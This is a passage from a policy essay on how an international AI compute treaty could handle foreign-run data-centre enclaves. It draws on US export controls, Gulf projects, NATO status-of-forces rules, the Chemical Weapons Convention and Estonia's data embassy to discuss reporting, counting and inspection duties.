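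Companies that met American security standards could avoid the country allocations. Those from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world if they kept no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. The total included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one aim was "keeping frontier training at home".

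Under the 7 per cent limit, the company in the example would have needed about 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide before it could place 100,000 in H. Building more at home would have allowed it to build more in H. The limit therefore influenced where companies put their chips but did not cap how many they had, so it would be a poor model for a cap on total capacity.

Companies from other countries, except the embargoed ones and Macau, could apply for "national" status. This gave each company a separate allowance in each country where it had approval, rising from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

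According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips that a company without special status obtained under a licence counted against the host country's allocation. Chips for a company with national status counted against the company's own allowance in that country instead, and chips for a company with universal status did not count against the host's allocation either. The same 100,000 chips in the same hall could therefore have used up all of H's doubled allocation or none of it, depending on the company's status under US rules.

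This approach avoided counting the same chips against both the country and the company, but it relied on a single government to approve the companies and settle disputes. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on who could approve companies, and some would suspect that the United States wanted that role.

The rule also covered how companies used the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security barred companies with either status from training the most advanced closed models outside the 19 countries without permission. They also could not rent out infrastructure for such training to customers based elsewhere. If O answered for training runs abroad, it would have to impose similar restrictions on its own companies.

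Nobody knows how well any of this would have worked, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. An updated note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), says that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

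### American chip controls since the rescission

The department took much longer to formally repeal the rule. Gayed (2026) reported the repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter published on 2 December. In the meantime, the United States introduced a series of narrower measures, under which where a company is headquartered often matters as much as where the chips are going.

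In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to review some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case if the applicant met certain conditions. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese operator could therefore have found it harder to get an H200 for an enclave in H than for a data centre in Beijing. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) describes guidance of 31 May confirming that the licence requirement applies to companies from embargoed countries and Macau wherever they operate.

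The latest measure took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

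The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. It exempts sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the sales. If a Malaysian company and a qualifying Malaysian subsidiary of an American company ordered the same chips for neighbouring buildings, only the first company's order would need a licence. The United States evidently expects its authority over the parent to prevent diversion even when the chips are in a country it considers risky. O would make the same assumption if it declared chips in H.

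### US operators in the Gulf

The US government has also relied on American operators in its dealings with the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) compares four projects there. They show how an American company can run the computing in a building someone else owns, though they are not enclaves, since none is known to be under another state's law. G42 is an Emirati AI company with close ties to its government, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

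| Project | Who owns the site | Who runs the computing | Operator's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud; G42 runs the building | United States for the cloud |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | US firms such as OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | Probably the United States |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs its own models | United States for the cloud |
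| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Saudi Arabia |

Microsoft's arrangement with G42 has the most detailed terms. The companies signed a binding agreement, with input from both governments, to obey US export law and prevent anyone from diverting the technology. According to Microsoft, G42 would screen customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. In September 2024 the United States approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, with restrictions on who could use them and how. These terms appear to apply only to systems that Microsoft operates, not to G42's other AI projects.

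Chavez also describes a preliminary agreement between the United States and the UAE that would reportedly allow exports of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year to the UAE. About 400,000 would go to American companies operating there and 100,000 to G42. A host rule would assign all of them to the UAE, whereas a home-state rule would assign four-fifths to the United States. Chavez expected the export licences to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. The nationality principle alone could not give the United States a right to carry out inspections in the UAE, but the UAE could consent to inspections in return for the chips.

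The United States has since removed the need for many of those licences. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) announced licence-free access to advanced chips for Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and certain American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) names eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and covers their subsidiaries. American restrictions on particular end uses still apply. But where no licence is required, officials can't use one to set conditions for a site, so they would have to rely more on their general authority over the companies.

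That authority may go largely unused. Chavez found no central US body that monitors how American companies' AI technology is used abroad, and warns that the host's sovereignty over the physical site could override American influence. If O were responsible for its company's chips in H, it would need a regulator that collected the company's records routinely, before anyone suspected a breach.

### Moving headquarters and mixed ownership

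A company can move its headquarters, and the July rule encourages two companies to do so. To keep their approval, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. If they succeeded, a home-state rule could transfer all their compute from the UAE's total to the American one without any chips being moved. A cap could instead encourage a company to leave a home state that had reached its limit for one that had not.

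Moving a large company's headquarters takes longer than selling chips and leasing them back, because shareholders, tax authorities and government customers all have a stake in the move. An agreement could discourage such moves by attributing compute to the ultimate parent's home state and, if the parent relocates, continuing to attribute it to the former home state for two years. A company could still plan ahead, but relocating on paper in December would not change that year's figures.

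Ownership chains are also hard to trace. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. A holding company in a country with secret ownership registers could hide the parent completely. Governments could require operators to prove who their ultimate parent is before receiving any chips. Chip suppliers could demand the same proof from operators whose home states had not joined the agreement.

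Even with full disclosure, the chips' owner, the operator and the customer may come from three different states. Suppose a Saudi state fund owned the chips in the enclave, the company from O ran them, and a firm from a fourth country rented them to train a model. American rules have applied tests to all three parties. The Diffusion Rule required the chips' owner to apply for special status and any separate operator to have it too, while the November 2026 rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. The United States could use several tests at once because it wanted to be able to refuse a sale on any of them, but a cap on each state's capacity requires assigning the chips to a single state.

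Supporters of a home-state rule would use the operator's home state, because the operator controls the machines and keeps the records. But "operator" can cover two companies at the same site. In the Microsoft project, G42 runs the building and Microsoft runs the cloud, and Richardson and colleagues' definition could include both. An agreement could define the operator as the company that holds the highest-level administrator accounts, which would make Microsoft the operator of its cloud.

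This test is harder to apply when a customer rents whole machines and installs its own software. The customer then has most of the control, but if it counted as the operator, the state to which the compute is attributed would again change with every new customer. Negotiators could attribute the compute to the cloud company's home state unless a customer took over the machines for a year or more. The cloud company would still know who had the machines and could cut off access, although it might not know what the machines were computing.

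### Objections from host governments

Host governments may see a home-state rule as American control of their infrastructure. O's regulator could order the company to stop a job in H that both H and G had allowed. Many governments build data centres at home to avoid that kind of dependence. Richardson and colleagues cite policies from India and the European Commission that present domestic data centres as protecting national interests or sovereignty. Chavez describes French and German cloud ventures with Microsoft and Google, formed in response to demands that American technology comply with local law. The Diffusion Rule added to the resentment, because some partners and allies complained that the US government never clearly explained why it had restricted them.

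Supporters can reply that the United States already has authority over American companies abroad and could use it without any treaty. An agreement could limit that authority, for instance by requiring O to collect only specified records, send them to the treaty body with copies to H and G, and promise not to use them for trade disputes or intelligence. H would gain the same authority over its own companies abroad, although this would matter little if those companies run few foreign data centres.

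Richardson and colleagues accept that the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it has done over access to data. H might agree fairly readily, since the enclave would no longer count towards H's cap. The United States might be more reluctant, since every data centre its companies built abroad would leave less room under its cap for data centres at home.

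## The case for dividing duties between states: foreign bases and chemical weapons

If a rule gives every duty to one state, that state will be unable to perform some of them well. H is not allowed to enter the hall, G cannot issue visas for H's airports, and O's officials have no right to enter the enclave. An agreement could instead separate the duties of declaring, admitting inspectors and answering for breaches, and give each to the state best able to perform it.

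Separating the duties could also make an agreement easier to reach, because the three governments would not have to settle which state the enclave's compute is attributed to before anyone could declare it. G could agree to declare the chips without conceding that they count against its cap, and H could help inspectors reach the building without accepting blame for what they found there.

### Foreign military bases

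A military base abroad is almost always the territory of the country that hosts it. Ramstein, a large American air base in Germany, is German territory. The state that sends the troops and the state that receives them settle the troops' legal position in a treaty called a status-of-forces agreement. The Government of Canada's *North Atlantic Treaty Status of Forces Agreement* (1953) gives the text of the best-known example, which NATO's members signed in London in June 1951. Article I defines the receiving state as the one "in the territory of which" the force is located, and Article II obliges the troops to respect that state's law. Neither provision would make sense if a base were outside the receiving state's territory.

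The British Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus are an exception. Britain kept Akrotiri and Dhekelia, about 3 per cent of the island, when Cyprus became independent in 1960, and they are still British territory with their own courts and police. Britain would be the host state of a data centre at Akrotiri, and there would be no guest state, so the data centre would not be an enclave. Britain promised in 1960 to develop the areas only for military purposes, which makes a commercial data centre there unlikely.

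The American naval base at Guantánamo Bay is closer to an enclave. In the 1903 lease, Cuba kept ultimate sovereignty over the land and gave the United States complete jurisdiction and control. A territorial rule would assign a data centre there to Cuba, and a rule based on jurisdiction would assign it to the United States.

A soldier abroad can break two states' laws with one act. Article VII of the NATO agreement determines which state may prosecute.

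| Offence by a member of the force | Example | Who may prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sending state's law punishes it | Disobeying an officer | Sending state only |
| Only the receiving state's law punishes it | Breaking a purely local rule | Receiving state only |
| Both laws punish it, and it arose from official duty or harmed only the sending state or its own people | Stealing from another soldier | Both; the sending state has the primary right |
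| Both laws punish it, in any other case | Robbing a shop in town | Both; the receiving state has the primary right |

A state with the primary right can decline to use it, but must then notify the other state as soon as practicable. The two states must also help each other with arrests and evidence. Once either has tried a soldier, the other generally cannot try them again for the same offence in the same territory.

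An agreement on enclaves could use the same structure. If G banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and H had no such law, only G could prosecute an engineer who started one. If both states banned such runs, G might have the primary right to prosecute, and H could act if G declined. But the NATO text would not apply to most people in the example enclave, because it covers troops and civilian employees of the sending state's armed services, and the enclave's engineers work for a private company from O. The precedent therefore fits a private hub, where G could use its own staff, better than an extended one.

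Article VIII divides the cost when troops on duty injure people or damage private property. Victims claim against the receiving state under that state's own law, so they do not have to pursue a foreign army. The receiving state pays and then recovers part of the money. If one sending state alone was responsible, it bears 75 per cent and the receiving state 25 per cent. If two sending states were responsible, or nobody can tell which of their forces did the damage, the two pay equal shares and the receiving state pays half as much as each. On an award of $10 million, each sending state would pay $4 million and the receiving state $2 million. The receiving state proposes the division, which takes effect if a sending state does not reply within two months.

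These rules applied together in February 1998, when a low-flying American military jet cut the cable of a cable car near Cavalese, in the Italian Alps, and killed 20 people. The crew were on duty, so the United States had the primary right to prosecute, and an American court-martial acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. Italy compensated the families, and the United States reimbursed three-quarters of the money. Both governments knew who could hold the trial and who had to pay, but the acquittal still caused outrage in Italy. If a dangerous model came out of the enclave, H's public might be just as unwilling to leave the matter to G's courts.

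The NATO agreement shows that states can share legal authority over a site for decades without changing the border. But its parties are allies, and it deals with individual crimes and claims for damages. It has no rules for outside inspections of what a base contains.

### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have such rules. It bans chemical weapons, and its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check that parties have declared and destroyed them. Its negotiators had to decide who would declare weapons that one state kept on another's soil, and they required both states to report them.

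The *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives separate reporting duties to the state that holds chemical weapons and the state on whose territory they are located. Under Article III(1)(a)(ii), a state must report the precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons "it owns or possesses", or that are in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". Under Article III(1)(a)(iii), it must also report any weapons on its territory that are "owned and possessed by another State" and are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. Article III(1)(c)(iii) sets a similar rule for factories that made such weapons. A state must submit both kinds of report within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for it.

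If G kept nerve gas at a military base in H, G would therefore file the full inventory and H would report the same stock. Under paragraph 4 of Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex, H's report must contain the same details as G's, and H must make arrangements with G to ensure that the declarations are made. If H cannot do this, it must "state the reasons therefor".

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that negotiators allowed the exception because legal or political constraints may prevent a host from learning much about weapons that are clearly under another state's control. But if the other state is a party, it has an "unqualified obligation" to file the complete inventory, so G could not defend a gap in its own declaration by pointing to H's.

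The exception is narrow, because another state must own the weapons, possess them and have jurisdiction or control over the place where they are. A private hub would probably pass an equivalent test for chips if G had bought the hardware and ran the site. The example enclave would fail because a company, not a state, owns the chips. H would then probably owe a full declaration with no allowance for missing details, because the American analysis counts a state's whole territory as a place under its jurisdiction. G would owe one too if its authority over the hall amounted to jurisdiction. Copying Article III word for word would therefore put the heaviest duty on H in the type of hub where a private company is most likely to run a large AI cluster.

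### Inspecting a site on another state's territory

Part I of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* distinguishes two roles. Paragraph 8 defines the "Host State" as a state "on whose territory lie facilities or areas of another State", if that other state is a party and the sites are subject to inspection. Under paragraph 12, the "Inspected State Party" can be the state whose facility is on the host's territory. Read alone, paragraph 12 could also cover the host, since the inspection takes place on its territory. Part II assigns the practical duties, which depend on which of the two states have joined the Convention.

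| Situation | Rule in Part II | Duty of the state whose site it is | Duty of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states are parties | Paragraph 19 | Must "exercise the rights and fulfil the obligations" of inspection | "Shall facilitate the inspection" and provide support |
| Only the state whose site it is has joined | Paragraph 20 | Must take "all necessary measures" to ensure inspection, and to get the host to accept inspectors | None, as a non-party |
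| Only the host has joined | Paragraph 21 | None, as a non-party | Must take all measures required of both an inspected state and a host |

If G and H were both parties, paragraph 19 would make G responsible for opening the hall in the enclave, and H would have to help inspectors reach it in good time. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, makes the state where the site is located responsible for access, so H would have to open a hall it had promised not to interfere with.

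If the party responsible under paragraph 20 or 21 cannot secure access, it must demonstrate that it took all necessary measures. H would have to show what it had asked of G, what G had answered and what else it had tried, because a letter saying that the hall was inviolable would not be enough.

Other paragraphs deal with practical details that could otherwise delay an inspection. Under paragraph 9, both the host and the inspected state must have accepted the inspectors. If a treaty body had 200 inspectors, and H rejected 20 of them and G a different 30, it could send 150 to the enclave. Under paragraph 5, a state cannot try to remove individual members of the team once it has been notified of an inspection. Paragraph 34 requires the OPCW to notify both states simultaneously, so neither can claim that the other was slow to forward the notice. Paragraph 36 allows 12 hours from the inspectors'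 arrival at the point of entry to their arrival at the site.

### Whether states have used the host-state clauses

No public record appears to show a state reporting another state's chemical weapons under Article III(1)(a)(iii), or an inspection under paragraphs 19 to 21. States' declarations are largely confidential, so the clauses may have been used without public knowledge, but there was probably little for them to cover. The United States removed its chemical weapons from Okinawa in 1971 and from West Germany in 1990, years before the Convention took effect. In 2023, it finished destroying the last stockpile that any party had declared, according to the OPCW (2024).

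Two related practices could be mistaken for use of the clauses. The OPCW (2018) listed recovered chemical weapons, confirmed or suspected to be abandoned, on the territory of two parties at the end of 2017. The Convention has separate rules for abandoned weapons because it defines them as ones left without the territorial state's consent, whereas H would have invited the enclave. In 2014, inspectors also verified the destruction of Syrian chemical weapons outside Syria (OPCW, 2015). The UN Security Council had specially authorised other countries to take and destroy those weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how a host would treat another state's permanent site.

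No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The host-state clauses therefore show that almost every government has accepted a division of duties on paper, but not that a host and a guest state would cooperate when inspectors arrived. Soviet inspections of American missile bases in Western Europe, under a 1987 treaty, are better evidence on that point.

The Convention also treats foreign stockpiles as temporary. Under Article IV(11), a host must make the "fullest efforts" to have another state's weapons removed from its territory within a year. H would want the enclave to stay for decades, so an AI agreement would need reports that both governments could keep filing for that long.

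### Two reports for one data centre

A version of the Convention's rules for compute could read as follows:

1. A guest state shall declare every enclave under its law, giving the location, the operator, and the number, types and serial numbers of the AI chips. It shall update the declaration every 90 days.
2. A host state shall report every enclave on its territory, whatever its size, giving the location and boundaries, the guest state, the operator, the capacity of the power supply and the electricity used each month.
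3. A host state shall make the arrangements with the guest state that are needed for both reports. If it cannot supply an item, it shall state why.
4. Until a guest state has filed its declaration, the host state shall be responsible for declaring the chips.
5. The treaty body shall compare the two reports within 30 days and ask both states to explain any difference.

The host's notice is deliberately shorter than the report the Convention requires. H can learn the address, boundaries and electricity use without entering the hall, so it would have little reason to claim that it could not comply. But a host that owes only this notice has less reason to bargain for information before it signs a hosting agreement than one that owes a full inventory. The third and fourth clauses are meant to preserve some of that incentive. The fourth would make H responsible for the whole declaration if G filed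 nothing.

These clauses would require G and H each to file a report on the enclave, so they could no longer leave it out of both registers by disputing the meaning of "jurisdiction", as they could under MIRI's draft. If H reported the enclave and G did not, the treaty body would know which government to ask. To hide the site, both governments would have to break the agreement, and each would have to trust the other to stay silent for years, despite changes of government and disputes over money.

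The second clause has no minimum size because two neighbouring halls under different laws can together pass a threshold, such as MIRI's, that neither reaches alone. H would notify the treaty body of a foreign hall in the building, and the boundary map would show what was beside it. For a data embassy such as Estonia's in Luxembourg, the notice would describe a secure room with a modest power supply, and the treaty body probably wouldn't need to inquire further.

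The comparison would work best on large discrepancies. At full power, the enclave's 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts. The whole site would draw 98 if cooling and other equipment used 0.4 watts for every watt the chips used. If G declared only 90,000 chips, the treaty body would expect the site to draw at most 88 megawatts, and a reading of 98 would expose the false figure. But if the chips averaged less than 90 per cent of their maximum power, the reading would stay below 88 and the reports would appear to match. The 10,000 undeclared chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Inspectors could therefore use the reports to decide where to go, but they would still need to count the chips inside the hall.

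The two reports also need independent sources. If H got its electricity figures from the company, the treaty body would be comparing two reports based on the same company's information. H should take the readings from its own grid operator. If the enclave had its own gas turbines, H would also have to meter the gas, or the site could grow without any change in the grid figures.

These clauses do not require O to report, because the Convention does not base reporting duties on a private company's nationality. The company's home state does have a part in enforcement. Under Article VII(1), each party must prohibit banned activities on its territory and in other places under its jurisdiction, and must not permit them in places under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to such activities by its nationals anywhere. That last duty covers only "natural persons", so an equivalent rule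 for compute would apply to engineers who are O's citizens but not to the company that employs them. Negotiators could extend the rule to companies and require O to make its operators give G accurate figures. Bans on training runs could then bind all three states, while reporting duties remained divided.

Even two accurate reports would not determine whose cap the chips count toward. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no rule for this, because it allows no state a quota of chemical weapons. An AI agreement would need a separate counting rule, perhaps with one cap on the chips a state holds and another on the chips in its territory.

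### Blame, burdens and boundaries

Critics could object that dividing the duties makes it unclear which state is responsible for a failed inspection. Suppose inspectors land in H, wait ten hours at the airport and then find the enclave locked. H can blame G for locking it, and G can say that H's delay gave it no time to prepare. If a single state were responsible, the treaty body would at least know which government to accuse.

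Precise wording would remove much of this problem. An agreement could make H responsible until the inspectors reached the enclave's outer gate and G responsible from then on, with a separate deadline for each. The Convention is less precise. Paragraphs 35 and 36 of Part II place the duties of entry and transport on the "inspected State Party or Host State Party", and that "or" would let each government wait for the other. Paragraph 19 implies that the host would do most of this work, but a new agreement should make this explicit.

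Negotiators could make both states fully responsible for failures that could ruin the system. The Convention does this for abandoned chemical weapons. According to the American analysis, the state that left the weapons and the state where they lie each have a complete duty to destroy them, and neither can use the other's refusal as an excuse. The rules put most of the practical burden on the state that abandoned the weapons by requiring it to provide money and technical help. An AI agreement could likewise make H and G each fully responsible for revealing that an enclave exists, and leave the chip count mainly to G.

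Small hosts might also object to the extra work, especially if they had few officials who understood AI chips. The Convention's record partly supports this objection. The OPCW (2014) reported that at the end of 2013, five of the 190 parties had not filed their initial declarations and two more had filed incomplete ones. Its staff could not carry out verification for the five that had not filed. A year later, only two parties had filed nothing. Late reports are therefore a risk even in a well-established treaty, but most of the missing states eventually complied.

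The host's notice would be much simpler than a chemical inventory, because a country that can supply 100 megawatts to one building has a power company that meters and bills for it. Many governments would have nothing to report, just as 110 of the Convention's 192 parties had no industrial site to declare at the end of 2017. Inspections need not be expensive for the host either. Under paragraph 26 of Part II, the inspected state arranges the inspectors' transport, lodging and meals, and the OPCW reimburses it. The hosting agreement could also require G to pay H for the work.

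Disputes over the dividing line are harder to prevent. According to the American analysis, chemical weapons negotiators could not agree on whether a state that partly owns a company in another state "controls" a chemical agent that the company develops. The same question would arise under a compute agreement if G's sovereign wealth fund bought 30 per cent of the company in the enclave.

The negotiators solved this by applying "jurisdiction" and "control" to places instead of objects. States have clearer rules about who controls a base than about who controls a chemical, so a party became responsible for any chemical weapons in places it controlled, whoever owned them. The same approach would suit most enclaves. The Saudi draft law already requires a hub to be a separate building or a clearly demarcated section of one, and H and G could attach a floor plan to their agreement. G would then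 have to declare every AI chip inside the marked area, however often its ownership changed.

A boundary on a floor plan is less useful for training runs, which a customer may split between several sites. It doesn't work for virtual hubs, where customers under different laws may share a rack, so no part of the building is under G's jurisdiction alone. Under the fourth draft clause, H would remain responsible for the full declaration. H has ordinary authority over the building and the local provider, and can send in its own officials to count.

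## Who can admit inspectors to an inviolable data centre

Since H can send its own officials into a virtual hub, it can also take international inspectors there. Private and extended hubs are harder to inspect, because H may have promised to keep its officials out. A challenge inspection of the enclave would then need consent from both G and H, and how much each government can refuse depends on the terms of that promise.

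### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The clearest public example of such a promise is the agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed on 20 June 2017. Its text is in the bill to approve it in Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017). The databases that Estonia keeps in Luxembourg include its land and business registries. Talmazan's *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy* reports that Estonia was paying 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year for the space.

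Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempt from search. No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. The agreement presumes that approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures. Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity "from every form of legal process". Under Article 6, the data Estonia stores there count as its archives and are inviolable too. Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law.

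None of these articles mentions international inspectors. Article 3 bars only officials of Luxembourg, so on a literal reading it would not stop an inspector from a treaty body. But Luxembourg's government, in its explanatory note to the Chambre des Députés, read the article more widely, as excluding anyone Estonia has not authorised. Article 4 supports the wider reading, because it requires Luxembourg to protect the premises against "any intrusion". Luxembourg would probably have to turn away inspectors who arrived without Estonia's permission.

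Estonia could permit inspectors to enter at any time, because inviolability restricts Luxembourg, as host, for Estonia's benefit. Estonia might still need Luxembourg's practical help, because Article 2 obliges Luxembourg to provide access only for Estonia's representative, and an inspector accompanying the representative would have to pass through a building that Luxembourg controls.

Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not Estonian territory, although Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, described the arrangement to Talmazan as "our territory, our jurisdiction". His claim of jurisdiction is roughly right for the data. Luxembourg's explanatory note states that the centre is not an embassy in legal or diplomatic terms and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on embassies, does not apply to it. Even an embassy would not be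 Estonian territory. An American court held in *Fatemi v. United States* (1963) that an embassy is not the territory of the state that sends it. The court added that local police may enter to deal with an offence if nobody invokes inviolability.

Because the server room is in Luxembourg, inspectors would need Luxembourg's permission to enter the country and Estonia's permission to enter the room. If the room were Estonian territory, a treaty that gave inspectors access to Estonia's territory would also give them access to the room.

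Estonia chose a special agreement because it doubted that the Vienna Convention would protect a server room. Laura Kask, a legal officer in the Estonian government, explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court. Unlike diplomatic law, the agreement gives no immunity to individuals, which would help an inspector. If H and G copied it, H's police could question the company's engineers as soon as they left the building.

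Copying the text would also leave gaps in the protection of a commercial enclave. Article 5 covers equipment that belongs to Estonia, whereas in the example the company owns the chips. Article 6 covers data that Estonia stores, so a company's model would not become part of G's archives merely by being in the hall. But Article 3 covers the whole room, whoever owns its contents. A court in H might be able to order the company to hand over a server, but bailiffs could not enter the room to take it.

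### Embassies and the limits of inviolability

Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961) follows the same pattern as the Luxembourg agreement. The "agents of the receiving State" may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and the host state must protect the building against intrusion. The article does not mention inspectors from international bodies. An ambassador could invite them in, but they would have no right to enter if the ambassador refused.

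The Convention is stricter about emergencies than the Luxembourg agreement. Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a note for the United Nations, that the host may not enter without consent even in an emergency or when the guest abuses its privileges. After someone in the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman in 1984, Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone inside left the country under immunity.

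Governments considered exceptions to inviolability when they drafted the Convention in 1961. According to the United Nations record, one opponent warned that it would be dangerous to let the host judge when circumstances justified entry without consent. G would have the same worry about the emergency clause in its hosting agreement, because H could call a suspected training run an emergency. But the Luxembourg wording would at most let H's own officials in to take protective measures. It would not authorise them to bring inspectors to read the company's logs.

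The delegates also argued about wireless transmitters inside embassies. Many states feared that embassies would misuse them and that the host could not check. A committee voted to require "proper arrangements" for using a transmitter in accordance with the host's laws and international regulations. The full conference dropped those words, which, as Denza notes, might have implied a right of inspection, and kept only the requirement that the host consent to the transmitter. The host could therefore refuse a transmitter at the start but had no right to check how it was used afterwards. H would be in roughly the same position if it signed a hosting agreement without an inspection clause.

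The host has considerable power to refuse inviolability at the start. In a dispute between Equatorial Guinea and France over a mansion in Paris, the International Court of Justice (2020) ruled, by a dissenting judge's account, that a host can prevent a building from becoming diplomatic premises if it objects in good time and its objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. A data centre under a special agreement is not an embassy, so H would have even more freedom to refuse. Its best opportunity to insist on inspections is before it makes the premises inviolable.

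Article 41 of the Vienna Convention forbids using an embassy in ways incompatible with its functions, and Article 7 of the Luxembourg agreement forbids uses that conflict with international law. If G had joined an AI agreement, a training run in the enclave that violated that agreement would breach a clause like Article 7. But neither text provides that misuse ends inviolability. Under the Luxembourg agreement, H would have to negotiate and then go to arbitration. Each state would have two months to appoint an arbitrator, and after three months either could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments. The enclave could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in those three months.

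### A challenge inspection of the enclave

Suppose H, G and O have joined an AI agreement that has no special clause on enclaves, and H and G copied the Luxembourg text for their hosting agreement. The treaty body suspects that the company has exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ operations and decides to inspect. The stages below broadly follow those of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists in order.

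| Stage | How H could block it | How G could block it | How O or its company could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reply that G is the state to notify | Reply that H is | No formal role |
| Names, visas and travel | Refuse visas or landing permission; impound equipment | Reject inspectors, if the agreement gives it a say | O could reject inspectors only if the agreement gave it a say |
| Watching the exits | Keep inspectors away from the perimeter | Claim immunity for vehicles leaving the hall | Delete files or send them abroad over the network |
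| Entry | Refuse passage through parts of the building it controls | Withhold approval | The company's guards could refuse to unlock the hall |
| Access to the machines | Cut the power | Forbid staff to disclose records | The company could withhold passwords; O could forbid disclosure |
| Secret data | Search inspectors' baggage as they leave | Claim that the files are state archives | Cite customers' contracts, or say that only customers have the keys |

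Notice should go to both governments at once, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention's host-state rules. H would have to ask G for approval immediately, and G could let the 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft pass by not answering.

The inspectors then need to enter H, where customs officers could hold any chip-testing instruments they carry for examination. The Chemical Weapons Convention settles some entry questions in advance. Each party receives the list of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to respond on each name, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. Without such a list, H and G could argue about an inspector's nationality after the team arrives.

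In a challenge inspection, chemical weapons inspectors secure the site and monitor its exits before they go in. H could let AI inspectors watch the enclave's gate in the same way, so they would see anyone trying to remove servers. A hundred thousand chips fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, so the company could hardly clear the hall overnight. But it could delete the records of a training run in minutes, and it could send the finished model abroad without opening the gate. A challenge inspection is therefore much better for checking how many chips there are than how they were recently used, unless someone outside the company already has a copy of the logs.

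Inspectors need approval from G's representative to enter, and then cooperation from the company. G can order the engineers on site to cooperate, but the highest-level administrator accounts may belong to people at the head office in O, who are under O's law. If O forbids the company to reveal its customers' activities, inspectors could reach the right machine but have no way to see what it has been doing.

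The last stage is handling what the inspectors learn. Even if G trusts the inspectors, it may refuse them access for fear that H will copy their notes at the airport. The agreement would have to protect the inspectors' papers and laptops from H, as well as G's files from the inspectors.

#### When G is willing and H is not

G might want the inspection, for example to clear itself of a false accusation. It could approve the visit and order the company to provide every log, but H could still keep the inspectors out by refusing them visas. Appointing them to G's embassy would not prevent this, because Article 9 of the Vienna Convention (as reproduced by the Centre for International Law) allows H to declare a diplomat unacceptable before arrival without giving a reason.

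G could instead let the inspectors examine records from its own capital over a secure connection, while its officials carried a camera through the hall. The inspectors would learn a lot about declared jobs, but they could not be sure that the records covered every machine or that the camera had shown them every room. G would have shown good faith, and the treaty body could fairly direct its complaint at H.

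#### When H is willing and G is not

If H cooperates fully, the inspectors can reach the data centre's gate within hours of landing, but they could not enter if G refused. H would breach the hosting agreement if it forced entry, and it might breach its duty of protection if it let the inspectors do so.

H could still give the inspectors its electricity readings and customs records, question staff outside the hall and watch the exits. It could also stop a training run by cutting the power, but this would erase the machines' working memory. Saved copies of the model would survive, but nobody outside could examine them. Ending the hosting agreement would be too slow if the Luxembourg terms applied, because termination takes effect after 24 months, which is enough time for about 25 training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

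### Soviet inspectors at American missile bases

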